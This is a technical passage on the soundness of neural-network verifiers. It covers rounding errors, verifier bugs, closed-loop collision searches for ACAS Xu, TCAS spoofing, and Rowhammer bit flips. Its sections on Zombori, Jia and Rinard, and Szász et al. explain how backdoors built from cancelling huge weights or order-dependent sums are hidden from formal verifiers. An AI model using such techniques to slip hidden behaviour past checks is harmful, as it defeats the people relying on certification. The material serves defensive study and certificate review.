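The soundness proofs in the earlier sections assume exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. In practice, a verifier can report a false property as proved if its arithmetic rounds a bound the wrong way, its code contains a bug, or the deployed network computes different numbers from the network the verifier analysed.

### Rounding inside the verifier

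Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. This rounding can make a computed interval wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002], on a computer that keeps seven decimal places. Both ends round to 0. If the next layer multiplies by 1,000, the verifier computes [0, 0], which contains none of the true range, [0.00001, 0.00002].

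ReluVal prevents this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, the first interval becomes [0, 0.0000001], and multiplying by 1,000 gives [0, 0.0001]. This interval is ten times as wide as the true range but contains it.

The example is a simplification, because the 32-bit floating-point format can store 0.00000001 quite accurately. Serious losses tend to come from adding a small number to a large one. The format has 24 significant binary digits, enough to store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). Just above that, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so the usual rule rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. With outward rounding, the sum becomes the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2], which contains the correct answer.

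Wang and colleagues found that some of the counterexamples reported by Reluplex were false because of rounding. Their own program, ReluVal, computes the coefficients of its symbolic expressions in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and for that reason Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, consider the published version not completely reliable. Coefficients are harder to round safely than plain bounds. Rounding the coefficient of x up raises the expression where x is positive but lowers it where x is negative, so neither direction is safe if x can have either sign.

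Many other verifiers pass the problem to a general-purpose solver that does not round outward. MIPVerify, for example, describes the network with linear inequalities and on/off variables, which it passes to an optimiser such as Gurobi. Zombori and colleagues designed a network that MIPVerify verifies incorrectly. One neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight, at least 2⁵⁴. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver can combine the terms in another order and lose the 1. The rest of the network turns this discrepancy into a different class label. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of weights with three solvers, and MIPVerify reported a false proof every time.

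A reviewer would notice a weight of ω = 2⁵⁴, so other versions of the network spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, a typical weight is about 6.5. These versions misled all three solvers in at least 92% of cases when ω was 2⁵⁴, and in every case when ω was larger.

Zombori and colleagues then attached such a network to a digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on. The trigger was a value above 0.05 in the top left pixel, which is 0 in every image of the dataset. MIPVerify gave the same results for the altered classifier as for the original. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, probably because the two huge weights then no longer cancel. They expect other numerical attacks are possible.

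An attacker does not always need to design the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, misled MIPVerify about two ordinary image classifiers that had been through standard robustness training. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a correctly classified image until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
2. Find the altered image within the permitted region that comes closest to changing the label.
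3. Make tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors in the running network tip it into another class.

The test used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, it produced an image that contradicted the verifier's proof. The most vulnerable method was Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that makes larger rounding errors than the others and accounted for 32 of the 82 cases.

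The starting images were deliberately chosen at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, and most of the resulting wrong labels scored only a few millionths of a point higher than the correct ones. An image with a comfortable margin would not be vulnerable to this attack. The danger is greater if the attacker can also choose the network's weights, as could happen if a company accepted networks from outside suppliers because they had certificates. With control of the weights, Jia and Rinard could make CROWN give wrong results as well.

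### Bugs

Most benchmarks cannot expose a false proof, because nobody knows the right answer when one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers by planting counterexamples in networks during training. They chose a random point near the edge of an input box and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small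 networks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases must contain an error.

Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on neurons, each did so for 10 of the 20 hidden cases in networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces each block of values with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, including 19 for vision transformers. PyRAT reported none, but it could not run the transformers.

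α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and the library assumed that the distance between neighbouring pooling blocks always equals the width of a block. When that was not so, it produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Two verifiers that agree are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem if they share the code that computes the bounds.

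The yearly competition now includes problems of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 version of SoundnessBench in which every problem had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests for both false proofs and false counterexamples. It encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof in the Reluplex paper does.

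The scoring also discourages guesses, because a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one gains. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof incurs no penalty if no other tool finds a counterexample.

For the main track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. PyRAT had none, and neither did Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI programming agent. These counts include faulty counterexamples and leave out false proofs that no other tool exposed, so they do not measure false proofs directly.

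A verifier can easily catch some of its own errors. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug immediately, even if the verifier's final answer would have been right. Passing the test proves little, because the samples may miss the inputs where the bounds are wrong.

### The deployed network is a different function

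A verifier with perfect arithmetic and no bugs can still certify the wrong object. It analyses a network defined over the real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. The result of that rounding depends on the number format and on the order in which the computer adds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can use this dependence to hide almost any behaviour from a verifier. (Bánhelyi and Jelasity also worked on the MIPVerify attack.)

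The number format alone can change a result. In single precision (32-bit), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, but in double precision (64-bit) it is 1. The order of addition can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how the computer divides the work among its cores, and it may vary from one run to the next.

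Szász and colleagues added small "detector" neurons to a digit classifier that was about 98% accurate. Each detector computes a sum of this kind, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. They made two networks that react to the number format and three, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, that react to the order of addition.

The first network was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. The second did the reverse. For Order1, merely changing the number of images that the computer processed together was often enough to switch the behaviour:

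| Software and processor | Accuracy, one image at a time | Accuracy, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Order2 failed in only one of these eight settings, and Order3 in none.

They then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which they ran in three configurations. A verifier passed if it certified none of 100 test images. All of them passed on Order1. DeepPoly and three others passed on Order2. Every verifier failed on Order3 and on the network that reacts to the number format.

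Order3 shows why outward rounding is not enough. Its detector adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, where ω is 2⁵³ in double precision. Every sum in this order, including 2⁵³ + 512, can be stored exactly, so a verifier that uses the same order computes the interval [512, 512]. If the deployed network instead adds ω first, then the ones, then −ω, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which is outside that interval.

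Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding contains the deployed result if the verifier adds in the same order and format as the deployed network. If that order is unknown, then whichever order the verifier uses, some sums will give a result outside the interval when added in another order. Symbolic methods such as CROWN have the same weakness because they must also evaluate their final expressions in some order.

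None of the eight settings activated Order3's backdoor, so one could argue that Order3 is not a practical failure. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover all the orders a complicated system might use, because nobody can easily list them. The failure on number formats is harder to dismiss, because most of the verifiers ran in double precision, while the main machine-learning libraries use single precision by default.

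Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help. It evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 1, which is correct for the network on paper, but a network running in single precision gets 0. The verifier's proof that the backdoor never activates would therefore be valid only for the network on paper, and the backdoor would activate on every input in the deployed network.

The researchers suggest verifying the network as it will run when deployed. If the deployed system adds numbers in a fixed order, a verifier can use the same order, number format and rounding rule, so that its bounds cover the deployed outputs. This sacrifices some speed, because fast parallel hardware often changes the order. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit. Adding such numbers is exact unless the total overflows, so the order doesn't matter, and the rounding error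 in multiplication has a known limit. Jia and Rinard also recommend networks that avoid floating-point numbers.

### How large rounding errors can be

The detectors depend on enormous numbers that cancel. In an ordinary network, the possible error is usually small, and there is a formula for it. *TAO* (2025), a paper on tolerances for floating-point networks, derives the standard limit from the fact that each operation changes a result by at most a fraction u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most

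γ × (the sum of their absolute values), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

A neuron with 50 inputs and a bias adds 51 terms, so γ is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the absolute values of the terms add up to 100, the error in the weighted sum is at most about 0.0003, plus a little for rounding the products. Later layers can magnify this error, so a verifier has to include it in later bounds like any other uncertainty.

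*TAO* derives the limit for adding the terms one after another, but it holds for any order, because no term can go through more than n − 1 additions. A verifier could therefore allow for every order by widening each weighted sum by this amount, though its bounds would be looser. This widening would also catch the detectors, because for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ the formula gives a possible error of about 4, enough to include both 0 and 1. The formula does not apply directly to methods such as Winograd's algorithm, which add up different quantities from the ones in the network's definition.

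Shorter number formats make the errors much larger. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, mention hardware that uses 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸. If the hardware also added in that format, the error limit for the same neuron would rise from 0.0003 to about 24, which is too large for most proofs.

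Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in single precision its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A monotonicity proof over the real numbers would be correct, yet the deployed function would still violate the property slightly.

The most direct solution is to verify the deployed program itself. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record enough detail for this, so Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems as complete C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic exactly, on these problems. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems, wrong verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so roughly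 one verdict in five was wrong. Verification of deployed code is not ready to replace specialised verifiers, although the tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023.

Even the result of checking a counterexample can depend on how the network's output is computed. Until 2025 the competition accepted counterexamples that satisfied a query only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both results could be correct under the rules. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the query exactly, and the organisers ran the network with one fixed version of the standard software. If the output then missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on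 the choice of software.

### Proofs that another program can check

To protect against bugs in a verifier, we can have it produce a proof that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can confirm. Then only the checker has to be trustworthy. Verifying the verifier itself would be more direct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is a large library that runs on several platforms.

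The small network shows what such a proof contains. A verifier that splits on h2 has to show that f stays within 25 in two cases. When h2 is off, f = 2x + 3y and x + y ≤ 8. The proof for this case consists of two multipliers, 3 for the inequality x + y ≤ 8 and 1 for the inequality −x ≤ −4. Multiplying and adding gives

3(x + y) − x ≤ 24 − 4, which is 2x + 3y ≤ 20.

When h2 is on, f = x + 2y + 8. Multiplying x ≤ 6 by 1 and y ≤ 5 by 2, then adding the results, gives x + 2y ≤ 16, so f ≤ 24. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and then does the arithmetic. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

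For a larger network, the proof is a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. It also contains intermediate results, such as a proof that some neuron is always on. These proofs can become very large, which limits the verifiers that produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents a method for shrinking them by removing unnecessary steps. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that the property holds for a simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original.

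A checker helps only if it is more reliable than the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is open to some of the same errors. Researchers have also written a checker and proved it correct in a single programming language, but it does not support some basic optimisations and so works only for small networks.

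Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) take a middle course with *PICID*, which combines Marabou with a solver for logic puzzles and writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that other kinds of solver already use. An independent program called Carcara then checks the proofs with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID and already widely used. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave one unsound answer in the tests, and the proof helped identify the steps that could have caused the error. With an ordinary verifier, the same error could have gone unnoticed.

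Even a checked proof does not cover PICID's first step, which translates the network and the property into equations. Carcara can confirm that the equations have no solution, but not that they describe the right network. The equations also use exact arithmetic, so the proof applies only to an idealized version of the network, and the attacks by Szász and colleagues would work against such a proof. PICID supports only ReLU networks so far. The competition does not require most verifiers to produce proofs, although Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a long-term goal.

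### Reviewing a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate can do most of the following without knowing how the verifier works internally:

1. Confirm that the verified network file is the one in use, and that the deployed system scales its inputs and outputs in the same way. Like retraining, compressing the network or converting it to a shorter number format calls for a new certificate.
2. Compare the query with the original requirement, since a flawless proof of the wrong property is worthless.
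3. Find out what the verifier means by "proved", which version produced the result and how it handles rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, describe it as sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors, but do not say the same for graphics processors. SobolBox, another entrant in the competition, can report that a property holds on the basis of sampling, which its developer openly calls unsound.
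4. Ask for a proof and run an independent checker on it. If there is no proof, repeat the analysis with a second verifier that does not share the first one's library for computing bounds.
5. Attack the deployed program itself, on the hardware it will use, and compare its outputs with the certified bounds. A single output outside them is enough to reject the certificate.
6. Ask how far the proved bound is from the limit, and compare this margin with the largest possible rounding error in the deployed number format. If the margin is smaller, treat the property as unproved.
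7. Record the number format, software versions, processor and batch size, and repeat steps 5 and 6 when any of them changes.
8. If the network comes from an outside supplier, look for very large weights and for long chains of layers whose effects cancel. Since an attacker can disguise both, insist on a verifier that models the deployed arithmetic, or retrain the network from trusted data.

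## Feedback loops and false sensor readings

A certificate that passes all of these checks still applies only to the network. To conclude from it that an aircraft is safe, an engineer has to assume four things about the rest of the system:

- **The input describes the world correctly.** If the network receives a distance of 300 feet, there really is an aircraft 300 feet away.
- **The computer performs the verified calculation with the verified weights.** Flipped bits in a memory chip, for example, would break this assumption.
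- **The aircraft carries out the output.** When the network advises a left turn, the aircraft turns left, at the expected rate and without delay.
- **Good single outputs add up to safe behaviour.** A sequence of advisories, each reasonable for its moment, keeps the aircraft apart.

The assumption about single outputs can fail without any attacker, because each advisory changes the situation in which the network gives the next one.

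### Collisions in a closed loop

A property such as φ3, which requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, concerns one run of one network. But ACAS Xu operates in a closed loop. It issues a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the angles and distance that the networks receive a second later. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions in this loop.

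Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Every encounter starts with the intruder out of range, more than 60,760 feet away. Once per simulated second, they check for a near mid-air collision, which occurs if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Real encounters involve sensor noise, slow pilots and intruders that turn, but a safe system should at least cope with the ideal case.

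The method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds. The coarsest division had 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Keep only those earlier states in which the networks would actually have issued that advisory.
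4. Repeat until no states are left, which rules out this collision, or until the intruder is out of range, which gives a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

Step 3 would normally require bounds on the networks' outputs. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches a network, at first in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Only a finite number of inputs remain, so they can run a network of any size or design on each one. A collision found in the rounded system might not occur without the rounding, so they replay it with the original networks and use a finer grid if it disappears.

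The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original, unrounded networks. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters in detail.

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship starts turning right as soon as the intruder is in range and keeps turning right until the aircraft are 309 feet apart |
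| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship turns into the path of an intruder coming from behind, and they pass within 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship keeps turning right through the final seconds, and they are 498 feet apart when vertical separation runs out |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory jumps from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees |

The second encounter is the most troubling, because the ownship had already cleared the intruder's path. Based on the positions and speeds in the paper, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had kept flying straight. In the fourth encounter, Bak and Tran suspect that the way the input represents angles is to blame, since −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

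For the first encounter, they suggest extending the system's range so that the turn can start earlier. However, from the paper's figures, there appears to have been enough time. Flying straight would have brought the aircraft within about 490 feet, just inside the limit. Turning strongly right for one second and then flying straight would have widened that to about 650 feet. The first advisory therefore turned the ownship in a useful direction, and the collision came from continuing the turn for almost another minute. A property that checks one output at a time would not obviously reject any of those advisories.

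Such collisions are rare among random encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and an average batch contained 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there were only about seven in all 150 million. Designers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by the overall reduction in risk, since a system may be worth having if it prevents many more collisions than it causes, but this measure can hide encounters like the second one, in which the system creates the danger. Random simulation also missed the more extreme cases. With different starting altitudes, the random simulations produced no collision with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

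The same method can prove safety over a smaller range. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system has no collisions under their assumptions. That proof does not cover the original networks, which may give different advice between grid points. A developer could make the proof apply to the deployed system by building the rounding into it, which would probably reduce performance slightly.

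### Passing sets of states through the loop

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards. They start from a set of possible states, such as a box of positions and speeds, and repeat three steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set, using methods such as CROWN.
2. Put the states and outputs through the equations of motion to get a new set that contains every state the system could be in at the next time step.
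3. Check whether the new set includes an unsafe state.

If the bounds allow more than one advisory, the verifier has to follow each one, because each moves the aircraft differently and may select a different network for the next step.

The main difficulty is that errors in one step enlarge the starting set for the next. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, with x in [−1, 1], and once a second a small network moves it sideways by

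u = 0.5 × ReLU(−x) − 0.5 × ReLU(x).

The control input u equals −0.5x, where x is the vehicle's position relative to the centre, so the vehicle halves its distance from the centre every second. For x in [−1, 1], plain interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and u by [−0.5, 0.5], which puts the new position x + u in [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed interval grows by half at every step. After ten seconds it extends almost 58 metres to each side, although the vehicle is actually within a millimetre of the centre.

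Neurify's parallel lines give the much tighter bounds −0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25, so x + u lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, or in [−0.75, 0.75]. The set now shrinks by a quarter at each step, to about 6 centimetres after ten seconds. Plain intervals do badly here because the vehicle's position appears in both the network and the equation of motion, which creates the dependency problem.

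*Closing the Loop* extends this idea over time. It combines the copies of the network and the equations of motion for all the time steps into one calculation. It then encloses the nonlinear parts of the motion between linear bounds and propagates bounds through the calculation. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier can split either a neuron or the range of a state. The paper still describes scalability as the central obstacle, since current tools cannot handle the networks and motions of real autonomous systems.

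Bak and Tran mention an earlier proof for Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, that used symbolic interval analysis to bound the networks' outputs. The proof could allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but it assumed fixed speeds for both aircraft and took 227 hours of processor time.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), part of a yearly comparison of closed-loop verifiers, describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. No network has more than about a thousand neurons or 12 inputs, far below the limits for networks checked in isolation. All four tools took at most four seconds to prove that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. On the quadrotor, one tool needed 33 seconds and another almost an hour, while a third succeeded only after shrinking each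 starting range to a hundredth of its width. No tool solved the docking problem. The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but the set computed by one tool, CORA, grew out of control, as in the lane example.

How a network was trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. In a navigation task with two networks of the same size, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of inputs.

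The benchmark closest to ACAS Xu is VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below it, and the property requires the two to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot may respond to each advisory with more or less acceleration. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tested both the middle response and the one that brings the two aircraft closest together, and their results matched in every case.

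| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the property holds or fails depending on how the pilot follows the same advice. A violation here is less serious than it sounds, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end.

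How a tool models the loop can also change the result. Another tool, immrax, models the network as updating its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found that the controller for a pendulum violates its specification, which the other three tools proved for the version with fixed intervals. A closed-loop proof therefore replaces the assumption about single outputs with assumptions about motion, timing and pilots, which engineers can at least write down and test.

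### Correct advice for an aircraft that is not there

Closed-loop proofs usually still assume that sensor readings are accurate or nearly so. Suppose an attacker makes a sensor report an intruder 300 feet away, slightly to the left and flying in the opposite direction. If that reading lies in the input box of φ5, a certificate for φ5 guarantees that the network will advise a strong right turn. The network has behaved as certified, but there is no intruder, and the turn may take the aircraft towards a real hazard. The certificate also helps the attacker a little, since he can use it to predict which advisory a forged reading will produce.

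ReluVal's attacker can set the inputs to any values in the box, so the certificate covers forged readings in that range, in the sense that the output still satisfies the property. But the property only relates the output to the reading, and safety depends on how the output relates to the world. Training or verifying the network cannot fix this, because a network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If a real intruder and a false one produce identical readings, the output will be wrong for at least one of them.

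There is good evidence of such attacks on TCAS, an older collision-avoidance system that almost every commercial airliner carries. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn, and TCAS uses fixed formulas instead of neural networks. To find other aircraft, TCAS sends out radio queries. It uses the timing of each reply to calculate the aircraft's distance and reads the altitude from the reply itself. The replies aren't authenticated, so TCAS cannot confirm who sent them.

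Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, carried out the first working radio attacks on TCAS. Working in a laboratory with a certified aircraft test system and ordinary commercial hardware, they made non-existent aircraft appear on a collision course and triggered resolution advisories, which are commands for pilots to climb or descend. They estimate that an attacker could do this from up to 4.2 kilometres away. They assume a skilled professional with about $10,000 of equipment and a fixed site within radio reach of the aircraft. The attack also depends on the crew following the advisories, as pilots must.

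TCAS applied its formulas correctly to false data, so a proof that its software implements those formulas would not have prevented the attack. Longo and colleagues cite a simulation of similar attacks on ACAS X, the newer family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The theoretical success rate was 44% to 79%, and the average change in altitude was 590 feet. None of this work demonstrates an attack on ACAS Xu itself.

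On 21 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could use these weaknesses to manipulate or disable safety systems. The warning, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025), applies to version 7.1, the current standard, and all earlier versions. According to *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), CISA considered such attacks unlikely outside a laboratory and knew of no available mitigation.

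Less than six weeks later, aircraft approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport began receiving false alerts. Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote to two cabinet secretaries about ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. They wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating outside its agreed limits. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing such technology on 1 March, the day of the alerts.

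Longo and Ratto's group reconstructed the events of 1 March from public radio recordings and aircraft broadcasts. Over three hours, eight aircraft received resolution advisories about an intruder that almost always reported the same altitude and was typically 370 metres away. No pilot saw the intruder, and it did not appear on air traffic control's radar. The group concludes that a transmitter on the ground was probably imitating an aircraft, and calls the pattern consistent with a deliberate attack.

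That conclusion is compatible with the FAA's, because a counter-drone system could have sent the false replies, deliberately or not. The reconstruction is circumstantial and cannot establish intent. Whatever the cause, working equipment received false readings during ordinary flights, and crews acted on them.

Protection against such readings has to come from outside the certified calculation, for example from authenticated messages or a second, independent sensor. Longo and colleagues also propose locating the source by combining the alerts that affected aircraft broadcast, a method that had a median error of 855 metres in simulations. The GAO, the US government's auditor, reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming and had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

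### Physical attacks that fit in an input region

Defenders of certificates can reply that some false readings are limited in size, and a verifier can allow for these by enlarging the input region. In the small network, suppose each sensor may be wrong by up to e. If the true values of x and y lie in [4, 6] and [1, 5], the readings lie in [4 − e, 6 + e] and [1 − e, 5 + e]. For small e, the largest output over this bigger box is

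(6 + e) + 2(5 + e) + 8 = 24 + 3e.

The limit of 25 therefore holds for every error up to one third, whether it comes from noise or from an attacker.

Enlarging the region works only while the same output is acceptable throughout it. In laboratory tests, Longo and Ratto's group made a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres, or about 6,300 feet, closer than their transmitter. The box for φ5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet. A version of φ5 that allowed for an error of 6,300 feet would be a bad specification, because it would require a hard right turn for intruders more than a mile away.

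Patches on images are a better case, such as a printed sticker that an attacker might put on a road sign to make a classifier mislabel it. In the input region, every pixel inside the patch may take any value from black to white, and every pixel outside it keeps its original value. A proof over this region covers every pattern the attacker could print on the patch and any lighting that changes only the patch.

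The attacker can also choose where to put the sticker, so one box is not enough. In a 28 by 28 pixel digit image, a 5 by 5 patch has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions. The verifier has to prove the property for all 576 boxes, each with 25 free pixels. Combining them into a single box would free every pixel and make the property false.

The proof covers only one image and one size of patch, so it does not cover a larger sticker, two stickers, or a sticker that casts a shadow on the rest of the sign. As a car approaches the sign, the camera's distance and angle change, and each new view needs its own proofs. If a patch hides the part of the object that determines the right answer, keeping the original label is the wrong requirement.

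Camera movement needs a different kind of region. When a camera shifts or turns slightly, almost every pixel changes, but the changes all follow from one movement. If the scene's geometry is known, a developer can calculate the range of values each pixel takes during the movement and give those ranges to the verifier. The MetaRoom benchmark, which α,β-CROWN solved almost completely, uses regions of this kind.

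The camera movements in MetaRoom are so small that covering one centimetre of travel in one direction would take about 1,000 proofs, and a one-degree turn would take 4,000. Covering every combination of the two would take about four million. The proofs also apply only if nothing in the scene moves and the lighting stays the same. They cover a camera knocked slightly out of place, but not an attacker who shines a light into the lens or replaces the image on its way to the network.

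## Attacks that alter or observe the hardware

If a fault changes a weight in memory, the computer no longer runs the function that the certificate covers. An attacker can also learn secrets without changing the function, by measuring the power the chip uses to compute it.

### One flipped bit

In the small network, h1 = ReLU(2x + 3y). Suppose the computer stores the weight 3 as the 8-bit signed integer 00000011. In the usual format, the second bit from the left is worth 64, so flipping it changes the weight to 67. At (6, 5), h1 then rises from 27 to 347 while h2 stays at 3, so f rises from 24 to 344. The proof that f ≤ 25 is correct, but it assumes that the weight is 3.

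The effect depends on which of the eight bits flips:

| Value of the flipped bit | New weight on y | Largest f in the box | Is f ≤ 25 still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 44 | No |
| 8 | 11 | 64 | No |
| 16 | 19 | 104 | No |
| 32 | 35 | 184 | No |
| 64 | 67 | 344 | No |
| −128 | −125 | 0 | Yes |

In the last row, the weight is −125, so h1 is 0 throughout the box and f stays between −3 and 0. The property still holds, but the network no longer works as a steering controller.

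Comparing the network file with the verified one would not reveal these faults, because the flip happens in working memory and the file on disk stays the same.

### Flipped bits on graphics processors

Bits sometimes flip by accident, for example when cosmic radiation strikes a memory chip. Attackers can also flip them, and the best-known method is Rowhammer. The attacker's program accesses one row of cells in ordinary computer memory so rapidly that charge leaks from nearby rows until some of their bits change. The program needs no permission to write to those rows, which may hold another user's data.

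*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics processor, the kind of hardware that runs most large neural networks. The attack flipped a total of eight bits across the four memory banks tested on an NVIDIA A6000. The same tests produced no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Flipping a single bit was enough to ruin each of five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. The worst flip reduced the accuracy of one of them, ResNet50, from 80% to 0.02%. Average accuracy across the five fell from 71% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among the dataset's 1,000 categories.

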